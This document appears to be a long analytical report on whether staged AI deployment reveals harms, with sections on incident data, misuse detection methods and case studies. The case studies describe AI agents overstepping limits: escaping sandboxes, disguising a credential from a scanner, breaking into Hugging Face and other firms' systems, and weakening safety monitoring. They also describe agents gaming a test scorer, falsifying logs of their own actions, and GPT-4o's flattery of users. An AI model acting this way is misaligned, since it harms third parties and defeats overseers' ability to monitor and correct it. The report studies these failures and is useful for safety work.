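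Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports that businesses notified Japan's privacy regulator of 830 cases of unauthorized access between 1 and 16 October. They had reported 303 in September, an average of about 190 a month from April to August, and 1,256 in the entire previous fiscal year. That is about 52 a day in October, 10 in September and between 3 and 4 in the previous fiscal year. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the full total is higher.

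Better reporting alone probably doesn't explain a fivefold rise within weeks. Even if businesses now report every breach, they would have had to be reporting less than a fifth of them in September. But one attack can produce many reports. Nippon.com's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests how. If hackers break into a payroll company with 50 clients, all 50 may have to notify the regulator. The number of attacks may therefore have risen much less than the number of reports.

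It is harder to say how much of the rise is due to AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), also from Nippon.com, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but a company that has lost its customers' data often can't tell what software the thief used. The record security patches also came in October, and they gave attackers an unusual number of published flaws to try, with or without AI. The Japanese figures are therefore weak evidence about the cause, though they are good evidence that something got much worse that month.

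### A $6.3 billion theft

In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation found months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that this Binance tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

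Whether the theft was an AI incident depends on the definition. The OECD includes events in which the use of AI leads to harm "directly or indirectly", so it probably qualifies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Binance loss is six times that amount, so under a similar test the only question would be whether AI contributed "materially".

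In principle, one should compare the thieves' chances of success with and without the tool. If hijacking it raised their chance from 40% to 50%, AI was responsible for a fifth of the expected loss, or nearly $1.3 billion. If their chance without it was already 45%, AI's share was $630 million. Nobody knows the real percentages. A simple tally counts the theft as one incident, the same as a fake photograph of two actors on a date. In a tally of money lost, the theft could outweigh everything else that year, and the trend would then depend on one disputed judgment about cause.

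The case also doesn't fit the usual argument about release well. If Segal is right, keeping powerful models away from attackers would not have helped much, because the weak point was an AI tool that the victim had chosen to install.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. A company needs time to find, investigate and write up each case, so the count for August and September was bound to be less complete in mid-October. The lower numbers after June therefore don't show that agents misbehaved less often. On 20 October, ABC News reported, OpenAI described two further recent cases, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

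The 19 cases can't show whether OpenAI's agents are more dangerous than a competitor's, because a company that looks harder for failures and publishes more of them will seem worse than one that keeps quiet. They would be better evidence about staged deployment if each came with the number of tasks the agents had performed and whether the model was already public, since public release can't have caused a failure that came before it.

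Incident counts can lag because even a government may not hear of a breach for months. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal, but the company did not tell the government until September, Information Age reported. Anyone counting incidents in August would have missed it. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Staged deployment is meant to keep harm small, and the harm here was small, but the people who had to respond did not know about the breach for about three months.

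### What the law requires

OpenAI's framework describes how the company learns of possible incidents (through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press) and how it decides whether the law requires a report. OpenAI promises to meet "the required deadlines" but doesn't list them. California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Deadlines that start when the developer discovers an incident, or its model's part in it, don't limit how long that discovery takes.

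The duties are also narrow. As Mengesha and colleagues summarize them, California's law applies to only a handful of frontier developers and covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. New York will have a similar law from 2027. The EU requires reports of "serious incidents" from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and from both developers and users of AI in high-risk fields such as medicine. Those reports go to different authorities, which do not have to combine or publish them. The EU's definition of "serious" also excludes many harms that most people would call serious. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports, so Australia very probably had no such rule when the agent entered the Medicare portal.

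These laws help regulators learn about disasters, but staged deployment depends on learning about small harms before they become disasters, and almost nobody has to report small harms. Outsiders will also learn little from reports that stay confidential. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the EU code asked developers for the chain of events and the root cause of each serious incident, which are needed to tell a new failure from a repeat. However, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that collecting reports does not reduce risk unless somebody analyzes them, and that comparing them requires a common set of categories.

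### A pattern that would count as failure

Suppose a developer's last four releases led to 10, 12, 15 and 19 severe incidents per billion uses. Suppose also that the same team found them with the same search each time, and that a growing share were of types the developer had already documented and said it had fixed. That would be strong evidence that staged deployment was failing for this developer. More use could not explain the rise, because the figures are per use, and neither could more attention, because the search stayed the same. Luck would also be a poor explanation, because four rates that varied only at random would come out in rising order once in 24 times. The repeated types would show that lessons were not carrying over from one model to the next.

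A weaker pattern should not count as failure. For example, severe incidents might rise from 10 to 20, most of them of new kinds, while use quadruples. The number of severe incidents per use would then halve. Whether the extra harm was worth accepting would depend on what would have happened without the releases.

Nobody can draw either graph from public data yet, because developers do not publish use, severe incidents and search effort for each model in a comparable form. The suicide estimates come closest, but they rest on one company's figures and cover only two years. A developer that wanted to show its method works could publish all three measures with every release. The figures would still leave out undetected harm, since a constant search effort can miss the same things every time.

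## How to estimate misuse that nobody reports

Staged deployment depends on people noticing problems, but incident counts leave out the ones nobody noticed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes recent misuse of its Claude models. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models. The hackers, propagandists and weapons engineers used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

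The safeguards on the stronger models may have worked. Some evidence for this is that researchers at Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities and turned to models they thought were less well protected. But Anthropic would also have found nothing if it had failed to detect misuse of Fable. If the company detects one operation in ten, it has a 35% chance of missing all of the first ten. Undetected misuse threatens the whole method because a developer that finds no misuse after a release will take the next step, whether the release was safe or the detection was poor.

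### Hidden from whom

Open-weight models run outside any developer's monitoring, and some of Anthropic's misuse cases moved beyond its monitoring this way. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write software for the state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not stop it.

Closed models can be nearly as hard to watch. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) explains that resellers send their customers' requests through pools of accounts, which can mask any one customer's traffic. Anthropic found one account serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Other attackers steal access keys from paying customers, so their activity looks like the customer's own. Some access also runs through services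 with "zero data retention", which store no text for an investigator to read.

Victims may not know about the misuse either. In two weeks of April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on its dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 users who had been promised human company. The studio had real workers handle video calls, so a suspicious user who asked for proof could see a real person.

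Authorities rely largely on victims to report misuse, and many people who know they are victims don't report it. In *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017*, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics found that only about 14% of fraud victims had told the police. Victims who do report may not know that AI was involved. Reporting would not have helped in Mali, where the authority was itself the customer.

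### What the threat reports contain

AI companies' threat reports are the best public record of detected misuse. Anthropic finds cases through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. Its September report describes nine influence operations, meaning covert attempts to manipulate public opinion. Anthropic found seven through its own detection or investigations and two through tips. One tip came from OpenAI and concerned fake grassroots posts in Kenya. The other came from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner and concerned a Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic.

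Anthropic graded the reach of most of these operations and gave the radio operation the highest grade. So outsiders had to point out the operation that had apparently reached the most people. This is a single case, and a daily broadcast is easier for outsiders to notice than a chat with Claude. Still, it suggests that a developer's own monitoring does not reliably catch the largest operations first.

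Google can look for misuse in both usage records and break-ins, because it develops a model and owns Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins. Its May 2026 report describes a criminal group's exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google was highly confident that AI had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code contained tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score. It did not believe the group had used Gemini, its own model, so Gemini's usage records would not have shown this misuse.

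OpenAI has the same limited view of other companies' models. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for other companies' video generators. The February edition (2026) says threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform", so each company may see only a harmless-looking part of a harmful operation.

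None of this provides a standard figure for detection delay, the time between the start of misuse and its discovery, though Anthropic gives some dates and durations.

| Case | Timing reported | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals using a victim's stolen key | Used for about three weeks | The key stayed usable that long |
| Activist hacker in Europe | Campaign ran for a month on stolen keys | Stolen access can support a whole campaign |
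| Researcher planning bird flu experiments | Several weeks and thousands of messages | Delay of weeks if detection ended the work |
| Russian team building a drone swarm | Began in mid-May 2026 | Delay of at most three and a half months |
| Former editor at Russian state media | False claims before Moldova's election of 28 September 2025 | At least two months before disruption |

Anthropic says it disrupted the operations in the report between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases can't show the typical delay before detection, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and novel. They also leave out operations that are still running undetected, which will have the longest delays. Detection doesn't always end the misuse, either. In May, Anthropic banned accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to its models, and the operator was back within days.

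The reports give no total for misuse, and a count of banned accounts would be a poor substitute. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity. But a propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, and the reseller's single account concealed more than a dozen customers. The number of people behind the banned accounts could therefore be much smaller or much larger than 832.

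Microsoft's figures have a similar limit. In July 2025 the company identified more than 200 instances of AI-made content from hostile states, over four times as many as a year earlier, according to California Insider. The increase could mean that the states made more of it or that Microsoft got better at finding it. Microsoft (2026) warns that some attacks become visible only when defenders combine records from email, devices and networks.

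### Measuring a trace that users leave behind

Many scientists have had language models polish their papers without saying so, and researchers have already measured such use. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues examined more than 15 million abstracts. They used each word's frequency in the years before ChatGPT to predict its frequency in 2024, then compared the prediction with the actual figure. Words that chatbots favor, such as "delves", were far more common than predicted. The researchers concluded that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024 had been processed with a language model.

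They could reach that figure without identifying a single author. Let *q* be the share of abstracts that would contain at least one telltale word if nobody used AI, *s* the share among abstracts processed with AI, and *a* the share of abstracts so processed. The share observed is

*p* = (1 − *a*)*q* + *as*

which gives

*a* = (*p* − *q*)/(*s* − *q*)

Since *s* cannot exceed 1, *a* must be at least *p* − *q*. For example, if the words would appear in 20% of abstracts without AI but actually appear in 32%, at least 12% of abstracts have gone through AI. If the words appear in 80% of AI-processed abstracts, the share that has gone through AI is 20%. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang et al., 2025) applied a related method to papers up to September 2024 and estimated the share at about 22% in computer science, the highest of the fields studied.

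Polishing an abstract with AI is not necessarily misuse, since many journals allow it, but the same method could measure how much malware people write with AI. Security companies keep dated archives of malware that go back well before ChatGPT. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage of the attack* reports that Microsoft has observed traits in attackers' code, such as emoji markers, that suggest AI wrote it. Google used similar traits to judge whether AI wrote one exploit. Counting these traits in each month's samples and comparing the counts with the trend before 2022 would give a minimum estimate of the share of all malware written with AI.

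An archive holds only malware that somebody caught, so the estimate would not cover the rest. Attackers can also remove traces of AI use. Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "delve" became less common in papers soon after people began to discuss it as a sign of AI. Anthropic describes propagandists who kept lists of banned words in their AI agents' instructions and asked Claude to make its text sound natural. The measured share could therefore fall while AI use rises. Researchers could limit this problem by keeping some of their markers secret.

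### Decoys, surveys and audits

A honeypot is a decoy computer that exists only to attract attackers. Since it has no legitimate users, attempts to break into it provide evidence about attacks in general, including those that real victims never notice. Reworr and Volkov, in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), adapted honeypots to detect AI agents. They hid instructions in the text that an intruder's software would read, which a person would ignore but an AI agent might follow. An agent would also reply faster than a person could type. Among more than 8 million attack attempts, they found eight probable AI agents.

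That share was about one in a million, but the study came before the AI-run campaigns of 2026. Repeating it every month with the same decoys would show how quickly the share was growing. It would provide little evidence about spies who choose their targets. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report, for example, targeted more than 20 specific organizations, most of them connected with Ukraine and its allies, and had no reason to break into a random server.

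Developers could also plant decoy keys. One criminal in Anthropic's report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search for keys that programmers had left inside. If Anthropic planted its own keys in such places, anyone who used one would be doing so without permission, and the company could study what they did. It could also estimate its detection rate, which none of the threat reports provides, by checking how many of the harmful sessions its ordinary detectors had flagged.

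Staff could measure the detection rate more directly by staging misuse. If they ran 40 mock operations through ordinary accounts and the detectors caught 12, the estimated detection rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 45%. If the same detectors caught 60 real operations that year, the real total was probably between 130 and 330. This assumes the mock operations are as hard to catch as real ones. Real attackers have more practice and more to lose, so the true total would probably be higher.

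Surveys of the public can identify victims who never went to the police, as the American fraud survey did, but not people who don't know they are victims. Investigators could measure that second group on the dating apps by contacting a random sample of the 25,000 users and asking whether they had suspected anything and whether they had told anyone. If 5% had realized the truth and 14% of those had reported it, the authorities would have heard from about 175 people, or 0.7% of users.

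In a random audit, reviewers examine cases chosen by chance, including ones nobody suspects. Tax agencies use such audits to estimate how much evasion their ordinary checks miss. Misuse of AI is much rarer than tax evasion, which makes a simple random sample inefficient. A service might have 100 million conversations a month, of which its software rates one million as slightly suspicious and nearly all the rest as innocent. Reviewers might read 10,000 from each group and find 20 harmful conversations in the first and none in the second.

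Scaling up the sample gives an estimate of about 2,000 harmful conversations in the first group. In the second, reviewers found none in 10,000, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, so the group could contain anywhere from none to almost 30,000. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from conversations that look innocent. To bring the upper limit down to 3,000, reviewers would have to read 100,000 of them, including many people's private conversations.

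Reading single conversations could still miss the worst cases. A weapons team in Yemen split its work on guided rockets across many sessions so that none would reveal the purpose. A Russian buyer of military goods sent Claude requests that each looked like ordinary office work. An audit should therefore sample accounts, or groups of linked accounts, and review months of activity together. Anthropic did something similar when it searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because Anthropic chose which activity to search, the result can't be scaled up to all users.

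### Counting with two detectors

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many fish in the next catch are marked. If few are, the lake must hold many more fish than they have caught.

Suppose one detector finds 60 misuse operations, another finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. The first detector found 10 of the second's 50, or a fifth. If it finds a fifth of all operations, its 60 must be a fifth of the total, which is therefore 300. In general, with lists of *n*₁ and *n*₂ and an overlap of *m*,

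*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 10 = 100 different operations, so 200 of the estimated 300 are on neither list. This estimate is very uncertain because the overlap is only 10. A standard correction for small samples lowers it to about 282, with an interval of roughly 150 to 410. Even at the low end, about a third of the operations would be missing from both lists.

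The calculation assumes that an operation on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. That is seldom true, because clumsy attackers are easy for everyone to catch. Suppose there are 600 operations, 100 clumsy and 500 careful. The first detector catches 60, half of the clumsy ones and 2% of the careful ones. The second catches 50, 40% of the clumsy ones and 2% of the careful ones. About 20 operations are on both lists, nearly all of them clumsy. The formula then gives a total of 150, a quarter of the true number. Since the two detectors caught 90 different operations between them, that estimate leaves only 60 hidden, when 510 are.

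Tips make the estimate too low for the same reason. When OpenAI told Anthropic about the Kenyan operation, it made sure that a case on its own list would also appear on Anthropic's. The estimate will be too high if the first detector bans an account before the second can see it, or if two companies don't realize they have found the same group, because the overlap will then be too small. The companies would need to finalize their lists before exchanging tips and then agree on what counts as one operation.

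There seems to be no published capture-recapture estimate of AI misuse, though the material for one exists. Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on attacks through hotel Wi-Fi, and Anthropic saw the same method while investigating the Russian spies who used Claude. A security company that works from victims' computers and a developer that works from its own logs are about as independent as two detectors can be. But outsiders don't know how many cases each company has found in total. Published case studies can't substitute for those totals, because companies choose the most interesting cases to publish.

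### How much can stay hidden

A large hidden share does not in itself break the second of the five conditions, that harm becomes visible while it is small. The condition requires someone to notice a type of misuse early, and one detected case may be enough for that. If a developer detects a share *c* of operations, independently of one another, the chance that it misses all of the first *k* is

(1 − *c*)^*k*

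If detectors find half of all operations, five operations are enough for a 95% chance of detecting at least one. At a detection rate of 10% it takes 29, and at 1% it takes 299. In the earlier example, where detectors found 100 operations out of 300, it would take eight. For romance scams, eight or even 29 cases may be tolerable before a new method is detected. For attacks on hospitals, 29 is far too many. No realistic detection rate is good enough for an engineered pathogen, because even one case is too many.

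A developer can therefore decide how many cases of each harm it could accept before noticing one, then work out what share of cases would have to go undetected to break the condition. It must do this separately for each harm and each kind of user, because an overall detection rate of 30% may combine 60% for amateurs with almost zero for intelligence services. When OpenAI released GPT-2, its staff suspected a similar gap in their own search for misuse.

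Detection also has to come before the next release. OpenAI's main models appeared about seven weeks apart in 2025 and 2026. If cases of misuse of a new model start at a steady rate over those seven weeks and each takes three weeks to detect, the company will have detected about 57% of them when the next model comes out. If detection takes a month, that falls to about 38%, and if it takes more than seven weeks, as it did with the Russian editor, the company will have detected none. Because safeguards take time to build, the delay would have to be even shorter for the company to add them before the next release. Protecting the first victims would require faster detection than that, since one group in Anthropic's report went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

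Only developers can say how close they are to these limits. They know when an operation made its first request and when they discovered it, which accounts are linked, how each case came to light, and how their software scored conversations nobody reviewed. They could publish the median delay before discovery and the results of mock operations without exposing any user or teaching attackers much. An independent body could compare several companies' full lists of cases in confidence and publish only the length of each list and the overlap between them.

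A service that keeps no text can't be audited for misuse afterwards, and a reseller may be the only one who knows who its customers are. After the biology cases, Anthropic concluded that its models' most advanced abilities in that field are safe to offer only to verified users, with enough data retained to identify misuse. That would make harm easier to detect, but it would do so by restricting the public release that is supposed to reveal it. Open-weight models have no central logs, so investigators have to rely on decoys, surveys and the traces attackers leave behind.

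## What was learned after particular releases and failures

Developers keep most of their misuse records private but have been more open about some of their own failures, and their accounts let readers trace a fault from the first warning to what happened after the repair. For each case, we can ask whether anyone foresaw the failure; whether it appeared in testing, internal use or public release; how soon people noticed it; what they changed; and whether it recurred in a later model or at another company. Recurrence is the hardest of these to reconcile with the claim that staged deployment is working.

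### GPT-4o's flattering update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

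Public use exposed GPT‑4o's sycophancy in three days, and OpenAI reversed it in about five. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the harm became visible only when exposure was already large.

OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while, yet none of the tests before launch measured it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the model's test scores were good and a small trial group of users liked the update. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company release a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

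That trial was a stage in the release, and it failed because it measured users' approval, which flattery tends to increase. Training on approval had probably helped cause the fault too. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A bigger trial would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer. If 10,000 people try an update and 10 of them are in a state of mind that makes flattery dangerous, their votes can change the result by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

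The evidence of harm to vulnerable users is thin. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. In an example from *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and the model wrote them. These reports are good evidence of what the model would write, but not of what happened to people who took it seriously. OpenAI listed mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns but gave no figures. Its own trial had created two comparable groups of users, so OpenAI could have learned more by checking whether people in distress fared worse in the group with the update.

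OpenAI promised to treat bad behavior as a reason to block a launch, add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' doubts and announce even minor updates. It also said one of its biggest lessons was that many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Laboratory testing could not easily have revealed this, so it is evidence for public deployment. Later safeguards include a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, which OpenAI was rolling out in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

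It is harder to tell whether the sycophancy recurred. Estimates by Mengesha and colleagues suggest that later models handled conversations about suicide much better, but that is a related, not identical, problem. OpenAI could check directly by running the sycophancy tests it built after April 2025 on every model since then, and could publish the scores.

### A pause that worked

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff a model that could work on a problem alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one test, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the task's instructions called for a public upload. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its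 sandbox, the isolated computer it was working on, and then uploaded the results publicly. In another case, it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognize it.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behavior, partly because each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

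OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It is a better example of learning than the GPT-4o case because a few people encountered the fault first, and the company stopped and tested the repair before continuing. But OpenAI gives no counts, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was. Even the limited stage was not fully contained. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public upload, but other people had already seen the model's method for training a small language model faster, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cite it. The leak did no harm because the method itself was not dangerous.

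The case supports a narrower claim than the one in dispute, because OpenAI's own staff found the fault, and a company that never released anything to the public could have followed the same steps.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its security staff found evidence that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

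The trouble had begun in May, when, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training that should have been isolated from one another started leaving notes for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages. By 26 May they were also using the service to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both around then, but the leaders who later handled the incident did not understand what was happening. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a hacking test. The on-call staff traced the alert to agents using the service as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop.

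In early July the agents' activity took the service down. OpenAI closed the security holes it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet by a new route and rebuilt the message board. The fixes had removed particular weaknesses but had not addressed the agents' tendency to search for more.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and some private data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could get a passing score on tasks they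 could not solve. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the account of what the company knew and when comes from OpenAI itself.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot". It also shows that one part of the company had benefited little from what another part knew. OpenAI already used software that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble on most internal use of coding agents and on many training runs, but not on these hacking tests. It estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. By the time of the breach, OpenAI had very probably also restored access to its long-running model with a monitor designed for this kind of persistence, but the hacking tests did not have that monitor either.

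### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's 21 July disclosure of its part in the break-in prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, starting on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company had found three break-ins by 24 July, the earliest from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. Another took data from a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

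Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error as well. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google learned of these incidents at the end of July and decided they did not require public disclosure. Google confirmed the facts in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them.

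The cases at the four companies are not independent, although they look like the same failure recurring. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) identifies Irregular as the outside firm that ran Google's test. Irregular also ran the tests in Anthropic's three cases, so one supplier's mistakes may explain the failures at both companies. The Anthropic and Google break-ins also happened before OpenAI disclosed anything, so they show that the weakness was widespread, not that either company ignored OpenAI's lesson. The weakness was also partly foreseen, because METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies, as The Decoder reported.

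The table shows how long each failure lasted before the company recognized it.

| Failure | Where it arose | Began | Company recognized it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Public release | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 3 days |
| OpenAI agents' forbidden internet access | Training and testing | 26 May 2026 | 19 July 2026 | 54 days |
| Gemini's break-ins | Testing | May 2026 | End of July 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
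| Claude's first three known break-ins | Testing | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | Up to 3 or 4 months |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | Testing | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |

The one failure that happened in public was discovered far sooner than the others. This supports OpenAI's view that real use reveals faults quickly, at least those that users can see. Hundreds of millions of people could notice the flattery, while hardly anyone was reading the test logs. But once Anthropic looked, it took only a day to find three break-ins. The long delays happened because companies weren't looking, which they can fix without releasing anything.

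### Whether the faults came back

In September, Anthropic reported the most direct measurement of recurrence. It recreated, in a simulation, the situation in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded the malicious software. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%, a large improvement that still leaves the problem unsolved. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better or worse on the real internet.

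Anthropic traces the break-ins to two faults in its models, a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task and a willingness to do harm to finish it. It had described milder forms of both in its reports on earlier models, but its audits before release gave no warning that the problem had become so severe. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would still have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

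OpenAI's record after July is also mixed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. The company also now required monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which its strongest models used tools. This monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI gave up training time and computing power for these measures, which is some evidence that it took the lesson seriously.

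On 20 September another internal research model escaped a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups, and that OpenAI's emergency shutdown failed. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any such training run. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that the company said in October it would end internet access during frontier training. By November OpenAI could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

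The September incident can fairly be called a repeat of July's if the remedy adopted after July was meant to prevent it. This standard is fairer than excusing any new hole in a different system, or counting any unwanted action by any model as a repeat. In August OpenAI said it had designed its new network controls so that one compromised program or service would not by itself give a model unauthorized internet access. A month later, one gap in a filter was apparently enough. By that standard the fault recurred, although OpenAI was still installing the controls in August. Two cases from October, in which agents weakened the company's safety monitoring, are further evidence that its models were still working around restrictions.

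OpenAI had learned to detect this kind of failure sooner, but not yet to prevent it. In the summer, its agents had unauthorized internet access for 54 days before OpenAI understood what was happening. In September, it paused training on the day of the escape.

### Failures that come before release

These cases are a serious problem for staged public deployment because the worst failures of 2026 happened while companies were training or testing models. Releasing models to the public in careful steps protects against such failures no better than releasing everything at once. The model mainly responsible for what happened to Hugging Face was never meant for release, so no release schedule would have made any difference to the company's staff, who were not testers or early users.

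Public experience with a related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would not have given much warning either. The version that also took part in the attack lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its commercial product. Developers remove such safeguards to measure everything a model can do, so the most dangerous version of a model is often the one that only its developer uses.

Defenders of gradual exposure can reasonably reply that the companies found these faults while few people had access to the models, that the damage was limited, and that the fixes followed within weeks. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved and locked away the model's parameters, which nobody could have done with an open-weight model. Public deployment had also produced some of the tools that would have helped. OpenAI found that the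 instructions and software around its public ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test. Its review system for commercial agents would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

This reply is right about access but gives staging too much credit for limiting the damage. The agents had gained administrator-level control of parts of Hugging Face's systems, but they were looking for clues about a test score, a goal that limited exposure did not determine. An attacker with the same access could have destroyed or sold what it found. The warning also reached OpenAI late, since Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days before OpenAI's own alert.

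Later failures may be harder to see. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than people, but the same skill would defeat an investigation. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

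### Mechanisms and frequencies

A detailed case can establish how a failure happened. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the break-in. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. That is strong evidence that apparently impossible tasks, combined with training that rewarded persistence, drove agents to cheat. It also suggests that an easy remedy is to check that each task has a solution and to reward models for stopping when it doesn't.

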